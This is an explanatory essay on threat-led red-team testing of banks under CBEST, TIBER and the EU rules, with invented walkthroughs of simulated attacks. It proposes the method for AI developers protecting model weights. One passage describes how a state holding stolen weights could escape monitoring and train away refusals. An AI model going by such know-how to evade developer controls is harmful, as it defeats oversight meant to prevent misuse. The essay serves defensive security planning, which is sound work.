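# Threat-led security tests of banks and their use as a model for testing AI developers

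## What a threat-led test is

A threat-led test is a simulated attack on an organisation's live computer systems and on the people who work with them. Hired specialists carry it out in secret while a public authority oversees it. Based on the available intelligence, they imitate particular attackers who are likely to target the organisation, such as a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or a disloyal employee. The term in EU law is "threat-led penetration testing", or TLPT.

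Financial authorities in Europe built the method for banks, exchanges, insurers and payment systems. The Bank of England has run its scheme, CBEST, since 2014. A Dutch scheme, TIBER (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red-teaming), followed in 2016, and in 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a common framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. *TIBER-EU*, a short introduction to the framework by the central banks De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank, explains the motive. Assessments had mostly measured whether banks complied with rules, and attacks such as North Korean hackers' 2016 attack on Bangladesh Bank convinced the authorities that they also had to measure how well banks could withstand attacks.

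The method might also work for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. A foreign state's main target at such a company would be a file, and a state that copied it would have it permanently.

### Scan, penetration test, threat-led test

About sixty smaller banks send their large payments through Oostkade, an invented bank. If its payment system stopped or paid the wrong people, the trouble would spread well beyond its own customers within hours.

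Once a month, Oostkade's IT department runs a vulnerability scan. The scanning program contacts every machine it can reach, identifies the machine's software and version, and checks them against a library of products with known weaknesses. This month it finds a web server that nobody has updated since spring and a router that still has its factory password. In *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends scanning at least monthly as a cheap way to clear out common faults, but warns that scanning cannot match the breadth or depth of manual testing.

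Before the bank releases a new mobile app, it pays two specialists to attack the app for two weeks in a penetration test. The standard definition comes from the Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), a glossary for financial authorities, which describes a test in which assessors, typically under specific constraints, "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of an information system". The specialists discover that a customer can read a stranger's statements by changing one number in a request. An automated scanner could easily have missed this flaw, because finding it takes some understanding of what the app is for. But the app's developers know about the test and have set up accounts for the specialists, who attack only the app. They do not phone the helpdesk or follow an employee through a side door.

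After both exercises, Oostkade's board still does not know whether a determined group could get from outside the building to the payment system, or whether anyone would notice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for compulsory tests, explains in recital 12 that conventional penetration tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical weaknesses, often in a single system in isolation, but do not cover a full targeted attack on an entire organisation, with its people, processes and technologies. A threat-led test covers all three together. For example, an employee might give away too much on social media, the helpdesk might reset passwords without checking who is calling, and the office network might have an open path to the payment network. Each weakness would look minor in a separate report, but an outsider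 who exploited them in sequence could move money.

Before TIBER, companies already hired people to attack them in this all-round way, a practice called red teaming. According to De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank, TIBER's novelty is the choice of attacker. The test starts by identifying who has both the intent and the ability to attack this particular bank, and the hired attackers then use that adversary's techniques. A threat-led test follows a few routes in depth and leaves most of the bank's machines untested. It is also expensive enough that the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives one test every three years as the norm. Because the test covers so little and happens so rarely, Oostkade still needs its monthly scan.

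### Who takes part, and who knows

Five parties take part. Inside the bank, the control team manages the test. At Oostkade it consists of the chief operating officer, who leads it, the head of security and two engineers who know the payment system. The Commission wants this team to be as small as possible and to have access to the board. Its members also need to be at a point in the hierarchy where alarms will reach them. If an analyst spots the intruders and raises the alarm, somebody who knows about the test has to hear of it before anyone calls the police or shuts down payments. In the UK this team is called the control group. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide for participants, likewise describes it as a group of senior people at the top of the chain along which staff report incidents.

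The law defines the blue team as the staff who defend the organisation and do not know about the test. At a bank, the team includes the analysts who watch for intrusions, the helpdesk, the people who keep the servers running and, where the test involves outside suppliers, their counterparts there.

The threat intelligence provider, a group of outside experts, works out who might attack Oostkade and what an attacker could learn about it, and writes the scenarios. The testers, also called the red team, carry out the attack. EU rules require the intelligence to come from outside the bank, but allow some institutions to use their own employees as testers under strict conditions. One company may supply both groups as long as it keeps their staff apart. The bank selects and hires both groups, but it cannot sign a contract if the authority finds that they don't meet the requirements.

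The fifth party is the authority, in Oostkade's case the national central bank. One of its officials, the test manager, follows the test from start to finish with at least one deputy. The authority approves the list of functions to attack, the intelligence report and the plan of attack. Under TIBER-EU the test manager can also refuse to recognise a test that the bank has conducted in bad faith or failed to keep secret. Only the control team, the two sets of providers, the authority and the bank's management body know about the test.

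### Why in secret, and why on live systems

The test is secret from security staff because they are more alert when they expect an attack than on a normal working day. A test they knew about would therefore not measure their usual alertness. The Commission gives this argument in recital 9, and the ECB even requires a code name for the bank in all documents.

A replica of the bank's network would be much safer to attack than the network itself, but it would lack most of what attackers exploit, because nobody would think to build it in. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which draws on thirteen tests, describes testers exploiting weaknesses such as passwords that staff routinely kept in spreadsheets or on open file shares, and helpdesks that made little or no effort to check who was calling.

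The Commission warns in recital 11 that attacking a working payment system can interrupt services, cause crashes, damage critical systems, and lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. The control team therefore assesses the risks before and during the attack, and can suspend the test. The rules also forbid testers from destroying equipment without authorisation and from deliberately interrupting a critical function.

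Here is how a test of Oostkade might go. In about four weeks of research, the threat intelligence provider learns that a criminal group has robbed two similar banks after ringing their helpdesks, and finds an Oostkade employee's password for sale online. It proposes several scenarios, and the leader of the control team picks three, the legal minimum. The attackers halt payments in the first, falsify them in the second and steal customer records in the third. Each scenario has a flag, an agreed objective in a critical system that the testers try to reach. In the second, the flag is a payment instruction for one euro, which the testers must create in the live system but not release. They have at least twelve weeks for the whole attack. In week two, a tester rings the helpdesk posing as a travelling employee and gets a new password. In week five, the testers find a spreadsheet with the login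 of a maintenance account. They get stuck at the entrance to the payment network until the control team grants them a leg-up, in this case the access that a supplier's technician would have. In week nine, they create the instruction. An analyst had noticed the maintenance account logging in at an odd hour but had closed the case as a false alarm. When the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about it, and within ten weeks the testers and the blue team replay every move and try out variations together, which is called purple teaming. The bank then sends the authority a repair plan with a root cause, a remedy, a completion date and a responsible person for each weakness. From now on, the helpdesk rings callers back on a registered number, and the maintenance account no longer gives access to anything near the payment network.

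The authority gives Oostkade an attestation instead of a pass or fail mark. The attestation records that the test met the rules, but does not certify that the bank is secure. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* says the test is meant to reveal strengths and weaknesses so that the bank can learn from them. The test also could not justify a pass. Reaching a flag proves that a route exists, but failing to reach it shows only that one team found no route in the weeks it had, under rules that real attackers ignore. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months and face no legal or moral limits, whereas testers' contracts forbid them to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. A leg-up can supply the access that a bribed employee would have sold, but it cannot show whether the employee would have taken the bribe.

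### What an AI developer has to lose

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers process an enormous quantity of text and other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's output. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and the resulting weights hold what the model has learned. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips and software can run the model.

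A state has several reasons to want such a copy. It would get the product of the developer's chips, electricity, data and failed experiments without paying for them, and might close a gap of months or years with a rival country. It would also avoid the developer's controls. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and close their accounts, but a government that runs the weights on its own machines escapes the monitoring and can weaken the refusals with some further training. It could then use the model for cyber-attacks or weapons research, or search privately for flaws in the version that everyone else relies on.

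Nobody can undo the theft of an AI model. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Once it does, it can't stop the thief by changing a password or blocking an account, because the copy runs without any contact with the developer. The thief can make perfect duplicates and pass them on, and no one can ever confirm that no copies remain. Newer models will make the stolen one less valuable to a competitor but won't reduce the harm it can do.

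Banks can suffer irreversible losses too, such as the leak of a customer file, but they can at least partly remedy much else that they fear. They can restore systems from backups, correct false entries and sometimes recall payments. Security specialists distinguish three properties: availability (authorised people can use a system when they need it), integrity (information is accurate and complete) and confidentiality. The three scenarios at Oostkade attacked one property each, as EU rules require. A payment bank has most to fear from a loss of availability or integrity, whereas a frontier developer's gravest single loss would be the confidentiality of one set of files.

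Banks and frontier AI developers also face different attackers, though this difference is less sharp. According to the Bank of England, the attackers that testers imitated most often in 2025 included highly capable state actors, criminal groups and malicious insiders. A frontier developer has to plan for top-tier state attackers, meaning government services that have the largest budgets, undisclosed software vulnerabilities, human agents and the patience to work for years.

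The ECB regards TIBER-EU as usable in every critical sector, and a fraudulent call to a helpdesk is not specific to banking. But the scheme developed in an industry whose supervisors could already order a test, read the results and press banks to fix the weaknesses found. EU law defines which of a bank's functions are critical. Outside testers must normally provide at least five references from earlier assignments, which requires a market with many customers, and there are enough banks for each to learn from the others' tests. There are few frontier AI developers, and these tests were not designed for the kind of asset they most need to protect. It is therefore unclear which parts of the banks' scheme would carry over to AI developers and which depend on conditions found only in finance.

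## The Bank of England's CBEST, from 2014

In June 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, recommended a programme to test and improve the resilience of Britain's core financial firms to cyber-attack. The authorities and the industry had been preparing for major disruptions since the attacks of September 2001. In *Managing cyber risk*, a speech to a bankers' conference in London, Andrew Gracie (2014), an executive director of the Bank, explained that these preparations were not enough for cyber-attacks. Unlike fires and floods, cyber-attacks come from criminals, terrorists and states, who choose their targets and keep changing their methods. An attack could also disable a firm's main and backup sites at the same time.

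The authorities had begun by sending thirty-six firms a questionnaire on how they managed the risk, according to Gracie's later speech *Cyber resilience*. But the answers were self-assessments, and CBEST was meant to show the Bank whether the firms' defences were good enough for the attackers they faced.

Banks could already buy penetration tests. According to Gracie, CBEST differed mainly in that it would draw intelligence directly from UK government agencies, with support from commercial intelligence companies, and would tailor each test to the firm's likely attackers. In its press release, the Bank of England (2014) also announced workshops where the firm would work through the results with the testers and supervisors.

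Participation was voluntary at first, but Hamblin (2015), in *Mandatory cyber-testing just around the corner, says Bank*, reported from the minutes of the Bank's court of directors that Gracie expected compulsory tests for "the bigger firms".

### When a firm takes a CBEST

The Bank of England's current guide, from 2024, lists three triggers for a CBEST test. Usually the supervisors pick the firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, regularly agrees a list of candidates with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets. A firm can also ask for a test as part of its own security programme, in consultation with the regulator. The regulator can also request a test after an incident, partly to check that the firm's repairs work. The Bank calls the supervisors' letter a request, but its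 table of responsibilities assigns the decision to the regulator alone.

The test then runs through four phases, which the Bank estimates take roughly this long: initiation (six weeks), threat intelligence (ten), penetration testing (fourteen) and closure (four). That adds up to about eight months, though the average project takes nine to twelve. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016) put the average at only six to seven months and allowed about ten weeks for penetration testing. The Bank now warns firms not to treat its timetable as fixed, because the time should depend on the services and scenarios to be tested.

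### Initiation: from a service to a list of targets

The regulator opens the first phase with a letter, and the firm has forty working days to get in touch. After a kick-off meeting, the firm sets up a control group, whose coordinator needs the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone. The firm also hires the threat intelligence provider and the testers. It must confirm to the regulator that proper contracts are in place before anything else happens, because testers without permission could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking. The contracts also entitle the regulator to see the providers' draft and final reports, which makes it harder for a firm to have an awkward finding removed.

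The main document of this phase is the Scope Specification, and the Bank of England has it drawn up in three steps.

First, the regulator names the important business services to be tested. These are services that the firm provides to somebody else and whose disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, the firm's soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders or the orderly working of markets, or could cause clients intolerable harm. In 2016 the Bank used the term "critical functions" instead, and the firm wrote the first draft of the scope. The regulator now writes that draft, so a firm has less opportunity to leave out a service it knows to be weak.

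Second, the control group proposes the key systems that support each service. It works out what damage losing each system would do and explains its selection to the regulator.

Third, the two sides agree on compromise actions, which are the things an attacker might do to each system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Testers cannot safely carry out a compromise action in full, because doing so could, for example, stop a bank's payments. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024), written for a sister scheme, adds a fourth step, in which the firm decides what the testers would have to do to prove that the action was possible. For an attack on availability, they might have to gain enough control over a system to shut it down, without doing so.

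Suppose the regulator has picked Marlpit, an invented British bank, and named its same-day payments for businesses as the service to test. The scope might look like this:

| Key system | Compromise action | What the testers must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-order system | Falsify a payment (integrity) | Change the account number on an agreed dummy payment |
| Gateway to the national payment system | Stop outgoing payments (availability) | Obtain the rights needed to shut the gateway down, and leave it running |
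| Archive of past payments | Steal customers' records (confidentiality) | Copy one agreed dummy record |

The three systems in the scope are the testers' targets, but the testers may go through other systems to reach them. For example, they may reach the gateway through the marketing department's computers if that is the easiest route. In STAR-FS, a firm that wants to put parts of its network off limits has to raise this separately when the testers plan the attack.

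### Threat intelligence: from an attacker to a scenario

The threat intelligence provider now has about ten weeks to work out who would attack Marlpit's payments, and how. The control group gives it an overview of the systems in scope, a list of important suppliers, details of recent attacks and the bank's own assessment of who might attack it. Real attackers would have to discover much of this themselves, but they have more time and can break the law. The provider avoids direct contact with the bank's computers as far as possible, since the security staff might notice.

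The provider writes two reports. The Targeting Report describes the bank's people, processes and infrastructure as an outside attacker would see them, including what the bank has published and what has leaked. At Marlpit, the provider finds a case study on a software company's website that names the bank as a customer, and an engineer's online CV that explains who maintains the payment gateway. If the provider finds a serious weakness, it must tell the control group at once, and the bank may repair the weakness. The testers can simulate it later, so the early warning does not put them at a disadvantage.

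The second document, the Threat Intelligence Report, profiles the likely attackers and turns the most threatening ones into scenarios. The profiles follow a model from the Bank of England's *An Introduction to Cyber Threat Modelling*, which describes an attacker by its goals, its capabilities and its way of working. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Report Specification* (2024) breaks the model down:

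- Goals cover the attacker's motive, such as money or politics, and the effect it wants, such as fraud or the disruption of a service.
- Capabilities cover its resources, skills and resolve, its access to the target (through suppliers or bribed insiders, for example) and its willingness to take risks. The provider rates the whole as high, medium or low.
- The way of working follows an attack through six stages: reconnaissance, preparation, infiltration, entrenchment (in which the attacker spreads through the network and secures a way back in), compromise and exploitation.

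The provider also grades its evidence, for instance by giving each source a letter from A for "always reliable" to E for "untested", and each piece of information a number. It then ranks the attackers by severity, which combines the capability rating with a score for recent activity. For Marlpit, it might profile a criminal gang of medium capability that wants money, uses stolen passwords and robbed a similar bank three weeks ago. The other attacker might be a foreign intelligence service of high capability that enters through software suppliers and was last seen five months ago.

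The activity score could understate the threat from Marlpit's spies. On the Bank's suggested scale, an attacker with an incident in the past thirty days is "very active" and one with none for more than sixty days is "inactive". The spies would count as inactive, although a capable service may have avoided detection. The Bank lets the provider select attackers on other grounds that matter to the firm, so a sensible provider would keep the spies on the list. A scheme for AI developers would need a different score, because their most dangerous attackers are patient and hard to observe.

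An attacker's goals affect its route into a bank as well as its target. In an example that the specification takes from the Bank's threat-modelling document, a foreign state infiltrates the high-frequency trading systems of a UK bank so that it can threaten disruption in a future crisis. It would prefer to coerce the British government without carrying out the threat, so it needs several well-hidden ways into the system that it can keep open for a long time. It might target the legal staff attached to the trading operation rather than the general helpdesk. A gang that wanted quick money might well target the helpdesk instead.

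The Bank wants each scenario told as a story, and borrows the structure from Gustav Freytag's study of drama, published in 1863. At Marlpit, the five parts might run as follows:

1. Background: two governments are in dispute, and the foreign intelligence service wants to be able to halt British payments.
2. Mobilisation: its officers read the software company's case study and the engineer's CV, and prepare their tools.
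3. Breach: they enter the software company's network, use its maintenance connection to get into the bank and create a second way in.
4. Harm: they obtain the rights needed to shut down the gateway.
5. Aftermath: they keep quiet and wait for the crisis.

The testers use this to draft a Penetration Test Plan. They must show which scenario each step comes from and which system and service it relates to. The Bank calls this link the "golden thread". For instance, when Marlpit's testers set up a second way in, they are imitating the breach in the spies' scenario, which leads to the gateway and so to same-day payments. An attack on the bank's recruitment website might be easy and embarrass the bank, but it would belong in the plan only if it led towards one of the systems in scope. The link also helps managers justify the cost of repairs afterwards, because each weakness comes with evidence that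 a real attacker uses it.

The phase ends with a three-hour workshop. The regulator receives the two reports at least a week beforehand, and the provider must address its comments before the reports become final. Under the 2016 guide, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also took part where the case required it. It spent about three weeks reviewing the reports and then presented its own findings at the workshop. Under the 2024 guide, only the control group, the regulator and the two hired companies attend, and an accredited outside provider supplies the required intelligence. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, still offers firms a free warning service that includes its own intelligence, and the regulator checks whether the firm has registered for it. Agencies may still help informally, but on paper the direct government contribution that Gracie singled out in 2014 is now much smaller.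 This matters most for attacks by states, because a commercial company cannot see secret intelligence about them.

### Penetration testing: the attack and two assessments

The testers finish their plan and submit it with a second plan for managing the risks. The firm accepts both plans, and the regulator is only informed. During the attack, the testers usually report every week to the control group and the regulator on the flags they have captured and missed. The regulator must agree to any leg-up, and the testers record it in their report.

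In 2016 the Bank described CBEST as an "outside-in" test, although the attackers it imitated could include a firm's own staff. The 2024 guide gives much more weight to attackers who start inside. The provider must always consider a malicious insider and an attack through a supplier, and the control group may give the testers a real user profile and a working company laptop. At Marlpit, the control group could give them the account that the software company's technicians use. The test would then focus on activity inside the bank's perimeter, where the Bank of England suspects defences may be weaker.

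The Bank gives physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a website with traffic as examples of attacks outside CBEST, and legal or ethical objections can rule out others. Testers can carry out a destructive attack up to the point where they could do the damage. The Bank suggests that firms explore such scenarios separately.

The testers deliver a draft Penetration Test Report within about two weeks of the end of the attack. The firm removes staff names, network addresses and similar details before the regulator sees it. At a review workshop, the testers explain how far they got in each scenario and give their opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and money. Though not a finding of the test, this opinion partly corrects for the limits on a hired attacker. The workshop must also establish that the test covered the agreed scope.

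Two assessments accompany the attack. They ask more generally how good the bank is at learning about threats and dealing with intruders.

The threat intelligence provider makes the first assessment, which covers the maturity of the bank's own intelligence work. The bank scores itself against a list of indicators and collects evidence for each score. The provider then challenges the scores, drawing on its experience of similar firms. This corrects the main fault of the 2013 questionnaire, because an outsider now checks the answers. In 2016 the assessment was due within two weeks of the final Threat Intelligence Report, when the attack had barely begun. The Bank of England has since moved it to after the attack, because questions about threat intelligence could alert staff to the test.

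The testers carry out the second assessment, which covers detection and response. They have spent weeks trying to go unnoticed, so they know what the bank's defenders missed, and they interview the security and incident teams to find out why. They must also finish within two weeks of the attack. The regulator gets the results of both assessments without the firm vetting them first. Until at least 2016, the Bank of England combined the results in its own report, but they now feed directly into the review workshop and the plan for repairs.

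### Closure

The control group drafts a Remediation Plan, and the regulator comments on it and agrees changes with the firm. Firms do not pass or fail the test. In a final meeting, the two hired companies tell the regulator what worked and what did not. Supervisors then monitor the repairs for six to twelve months or longer. The authorities also occasionally publish an anonymised report on common weaknesses, so that untested firms can learn from those that have been tested.

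### Who may carry out the tests

A bank that lets outsiders attack its payment system needs to be sure of their skill and honesty, so under CBEST it may hire only accredited companies. The Bank of England developed the accreditation standards with Digital Shadows, an intelligence company, and the Council for Registered Ethical Security Testers (now CREST), a not-for-profit body that represents the technical security industry. According to the Bank of England, these were the first accreditation standards for commercial intelligence providers to be backed by an enforceable code of conduct.

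Accredited companies must belong to CREST and employ people who hold its certificates. There are separate certificates for threat intelligence managers, simulated attack managers and simulated attack specialists. The certificate holders sign off all the important work. Pen Test Partners, a testing company, says that both lead testers in a STAR-FS test also need 14,000 hours of penetration testing (about eight years of full-time work), including 4,000 hours at financial institutions. If that is right, the supply of suitable people must be small.

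The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the bank chooses and pays the companies that look for its weaknesses. The Bank of England therefore requires a provider to tell the regulator if it suspects that a firm has manipulated the test, for example by leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning the security staff or pressing for a favourable report. The firm must report a dishonest provider to CREST. The number of such reports is not public, and a provider that reports a client can expect to lose its business. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for drafts and attend the workshops.

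### STAR-FS, the firm-led version

CBEST takes up a lot of supervisors' time, so it is limited to firms whose failure could destabilise the financial system. In 2024 the PRA and FCA introduced STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response for the Finance Sector) for other firms. STAR-FS uses the same method, and the companies hired to carry out the test still need accreditation, but the firm manages the test itself. It chooses which important business services to include, and a senior executive signs off the scope.

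STAR-FS is also shorter than CBEST. Its four phases take eighteen to twenty-four weeks in total, and the Bank of England allows only four to six weeks for penetration testing, less than half the time in CBEST. A test must include at least two scenarios. The provider relies on commercially available intelligence, and both assessments are optional.

The regulator gets a summary of the results, and a firm that disagrees with the providers' findings can add its objections before the reports are sent. A test that a firm starts on its own initiative may count as a supervisory assessment if the firm notifies the regulator, lets it influence the scope and sends it the repair plan at the end. The regulator can therefore insist on testing a service that the firm would rather leave out, but it gives up most of the close contact during the test and has to rely more on the honesty of the firm and the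 companies the firm has hired.

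## The Dutch scheme of 2016 to 2019: control teams, secrecy and leg-ups

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, learned about CBEST through an international working group on cyber resilience and consulted the Bank of England before designing its own scheme. The attacks work in much the same way in both schemes. According to *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019), the schemes differed mainly in the role of the authority. British supervisors ran CBEST and wanted firms to comply with it, whereas DNB brought institutions together to learn from the tests. Hielkema and Kleijmeer both worked at DNB, and Hielkema headed the division responsible for the programme, so their account is first-hand but probably favourable.

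### Building the scheme with the banks

In February 2016 a committee of DNB, the Dutch markets authority and the finance ministry decided to develop the scheme and run tests until 2018. The first participants, including DNB itself, were the institutions that the authorities had already designated as critical financial infrastructure. They knew each other from a crisis-management body for the sector.

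DNB made participation voluntary, partly to show that it trusted the institutions. By the time it first met their board members in June 2016, the heads of security had convinced most of the board members that the tests were worthwhile, so those at the meeting could concentrate on how to run the tests. DNB then hired a programme manager with industry experience and a test manager who had worked at a financial institution. It also chaired a steering group that included several of the institutions and made the main decisions.

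Some banks had hired outside attackers before and were willing to start before the rules were complete. The pilot tests took place in 2017, and DNB had itself tested too, to show its commitment and to learn what a test demands. In the pilots, each bank's intelligence provider first researched the general threats to Dutch finance, so several banks were paying for similar work. DNB's team therefore took over this research and did it once for everyone, which lowered the cost to each bank and made the imitation of attackers more consistent. DNB still supplies such a report, called the generic threat landscape, according to its current description of the scheme, *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)*.

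DNB did not require providers to be accredited, because the Dutch market for such tests was still young. Each bank chose its own providers, and DNB's staff took part in the selection. *Varying shades of red* (Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong, 2019), a comparison of testing schemes published by the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the institutions paid a third of the cost of managing the programme and DNB paid the rest.

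By 2019 all the designated institutions had been tested, and the committee had decided that each would be tested again by 2021. Refusing would have been awkward, since DNB also supervised banks. The Dutch experience therefore does not show that a voluntary scheme would work without a powerful authority behind it.

### Convener or supervisor

The institutions worried that the supervisor might act immediately on a finding, which would make them less willing to take what Hielkema and Kleijmeer call a "daring" test. DNB therefore placed its testing team on the central-bank side of the organisation, in the division for payments and market infrastructure. Supervisors took no direct part in the tests. Afterwards, each institution gave them a summary and a repair plan, and they could read the more detailed results on its premises.

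A head of security who suspects that her bank's old settlement system is weak might argue for leaving it out of a test run by the supervisor, because a bad result could lead to extra inspections or her dismissal. She would have more reason to include it if a convener ran the test. The arrangement also helped the banks learn from each other. DNB organised strictly confidential meetings where small groups of experts shared information in person rather than in writing, and decided during the meeting what to share. Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that this worked well. The experts would probably have been less frank if a supervisor had been present.

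However, a supervisor can choose a firm that would never volunteer, insist on testing the old settlement system and follow up the repairs. Kleijmeer and colleagues also point out that tests let authorities compare firms and supervisors can use a repair plan when judging how risky a firm is. But they warn that authorities new to such tests may treat them as something to pass or fail, which would make them less useful. They suggest that a more experienced authority might be most active while the bank sets the scope and scenarios, step back during the attack and return for the repairs.

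A convener seems the better choice where institutions are willing to be tested but fear the consequences, and a supervisor where some are unwilling. The Dutch arrangement also eventually gave supervisors a lot of information. Its main benefit was that during the planning and the attack, the bank dealt with officials who had no power to penalise it.

Today's EU rules keep some of this separation. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise a bank while running its test, unless the authority lacks staff or expertise. But testing is no longer voluntary for the largest banks, and the ECB, which supervises them, has published its own guide to the tests, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) by the law firm A&O Shearman.

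### The control team

In early TIBER tests the control team was called the white team, and it typically consisted of the head of information security, an expert and a board member. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) does not set a team size, because a bank with a complicated structure or many suppliers needs more people. Even a small team must know how to run a test, understand the bank's critical systems and have the authority to make decisions that could interrupt a service, so the ECB recommends experts with broad knowledge. An engineer who understands both the network and the payment software, for example, can take the place of two specialists, so fewer people have to keep the test secret.

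The bank's board delegates managing the test to the leader of the control team, who also needs a deputy. The team usually includes a senior executive, such as the chief operating officer, who does little of the daily work but can make a difficult decision quickly and in confidence. Lawyers and purchasing staff help when needed, and a supplier that runs some of the systems may send a representative.

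The ECB's estimates of weekly hours add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours for the control team's leader over about fourteen months, and 250 to 530 for each of the other members. They have to fit this work around their normal jobs without making colleagues suspicious, and the ECB suggests confidentiality agreements partly to protect the members.

Their most delicate task is deciding when to stop the response to an alarm. If the blue team spots the testers, it will probably respond as it would to a real attack, and the test is supposed to measure that response. The ECB therefore wants the control team to step in only if the response would harm the business or bring in outsiders who should not be involved. At Oostkade, for example, an analyst might discover the testers on an employee's laptop and disconnect it, and the control team would let him carry on. If his manager then wanted to shut down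 the payment servers or call the police, the team's leader would pause the test and stop her, while revealing as little as possible. Stepping in earlier would have been safer, but Oostkade would not have learned how its manager handles a serious incident.

### Keeping the test secret

Article 4 of the Commission's Regulation 2025/1190 requires the bank to keep the test secret and the control team to consult the test managers before involving anyone from the blue team. The code name helps keep the secret in everyday work. If Oostkade calls its test "Heron", an assistant who sees a meeting about Heron in her manager's calendar will not learn that a test is planned.

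If the authority refuses to recognise a test because the bank failed to keep it secret, the ECB still allows the bank to continue the exercise for its own benefit.

The test need not end when someone detects it. Under Article 11, the control team consults the testers and proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test managers must approve. At Oostkade, the testers might abandon the laptop that the analyst disconnected and continue from another he has not found, while he believes he has removed the intruder. If he keeps investigating and comes close to discovering the test, the control team might tell him about it and ask him not to tell his colleagues. The European Commission allows this for compelling reasons, provided the test managers agree beforehand.

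Detection can still spoil the rest of the test. PwC Belgium's *TIBER*, an account of the scheme from the testers' side, warns that one detection may set off the bank's whole incident response and make the later scenarios difficult to carry out. The later results also become harder to interpret. If the analyst catches the testers again a week later, it may be only because the first discovery put him on his guard.

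### Managing the risks of a live test

The control team's risk assessment has to cover the stability of the financial system as well as the bank itself. Article 5 lists the blue team's behaviour as one of the risks. If the defenders disconnected Oostkade's payment system to stop a harmless simulated attack, they could cause the failure that the testers had avoided.

The testers must also clean up, because a real attacker might find and use any hidden way they left into Oostkade's network. Article 7 requires them to remove such back doors and any malicious software, close the channels through which they controlled that software, and securely delete the passwords they obtained. They must also tell the bank which accounts they broke into. The ECB expects the bank to check before the attack that it can restore its systems from backups.

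Article 7 also calls for "scope and date kill switches". The Commission does not define the term, but the switches presumably disable the testers' software outside the agreed systems or after an agreed date. If the software spread by accident from Oostkade to one of the smaller banks that send payments through it, the switch should disable the software there. The testers may not add systems to the scope or change data in an uncontrolled way, and they need insurance that covers negligence and misconduct.

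Article 11 lets the leader of the control team suspend the test if it endangers data, equipment or critical services. The leader does not need the authority's permission first, which makes sense because even a few minutes' delay could be harmful. The bank could also use this power to halt the test just before the testers reach an embarrassing flag. The testers report to the test managers at least weekly, so the managers can probably spot a suspicious suspension and refuse to recognise the test.

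One of the authorities that Kleijmeer and colleagues surveyed would also pause a test if the testers found a serious weakness, so that the bank could repair it. An early repair protects the bank from real attackers, but it may close the route the testers were following.

If the test cannot otherwise continue, the authority may allow the testers and the blue team to work together openly for a limited period.

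### Leg-ups

The European Commission defines a leg-up as assistance or information that the control team gives the testers so they can continue along a route of attack. The testers must be unable to advance on their own, and there must be no reasonable alternative. A lack of time or resources counts as a valid reason for giving one.

An information leg-up might be a network diagram or the names of a system's administrators. An access leg-up lets the testers into a system or network directly, for example through an employee's account. Leg-ups can also substitute for resources that only a state has.

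DNB introduced leg-ups because the testers have twelve weeks to carry out an attack with several stages. They must get into the bank, move through its network to a critical system and show what they could do there. Hielkema and Kleijmeer explain that at a bank with strong outer defences, the testers might spend most of that time getting in, and the bank would learn little about its defences further in. A real attacker, by contrast, could keep trying for another six months.

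According to a tester at PwC, his team usually has to use a leg-up at well-defended banks. The testers first try several kinds of fraudulent email and often attack wireless networks and systems reachable from the internet. When none of this works, they use a leg-up because they are short of time. PwC sells such tests, but it has little reason to exaggerate how often its own testers fail.

The testers describe possible leg-ups and the deadlines for providing them in their plan of attack, which the control team and the authority approve. During the attack, the control team provides the agreed leg-ups as needed. Any new or changed leg-up also needs the test managers' approval. PwC points out that it can be hard to create a user account in secret during the attack, since the administrator who does it may not know about the test. With planning, the control team could have the account created weeks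 earlier for an apparently ordinary new employee.

Suppose Oostkade takes its second test three years after the first. The testers plan to spend four weeks getting in, five moving through the network and three on the payment system. If they haven't got in by the end of the fourth week, the control team will give them a laptop and the login of an ordinary employee in the accounts department.

The testers start with the helpdesk, which let them in last time, but it now rings callers back on a registered number, so this fails. The bank's filters stop their fraudulent emails, and they find no useful weakness in the systems that face the internet. In week three, the control team gives them an information leg-up, the name of the software that employees use to work from home. This does not help either, so at the end of week four they receive the laptop. In week seven, they find an administrator's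 password in an old file. In week ten, still unnoticed by the blue team, they reach the payment system and create the one-euro payment instruction that is their flag.

The team can report that it tried these methods for four weeks and did not get in. It can also report that someone with an ordinary employee's access, such as a disloyal employee or an outsider with a stolen password, could get from the accounts department to the payment system unnoticed. Oostkade should therefore remove the old password file and improve its monitoring, even though its outer defences held.

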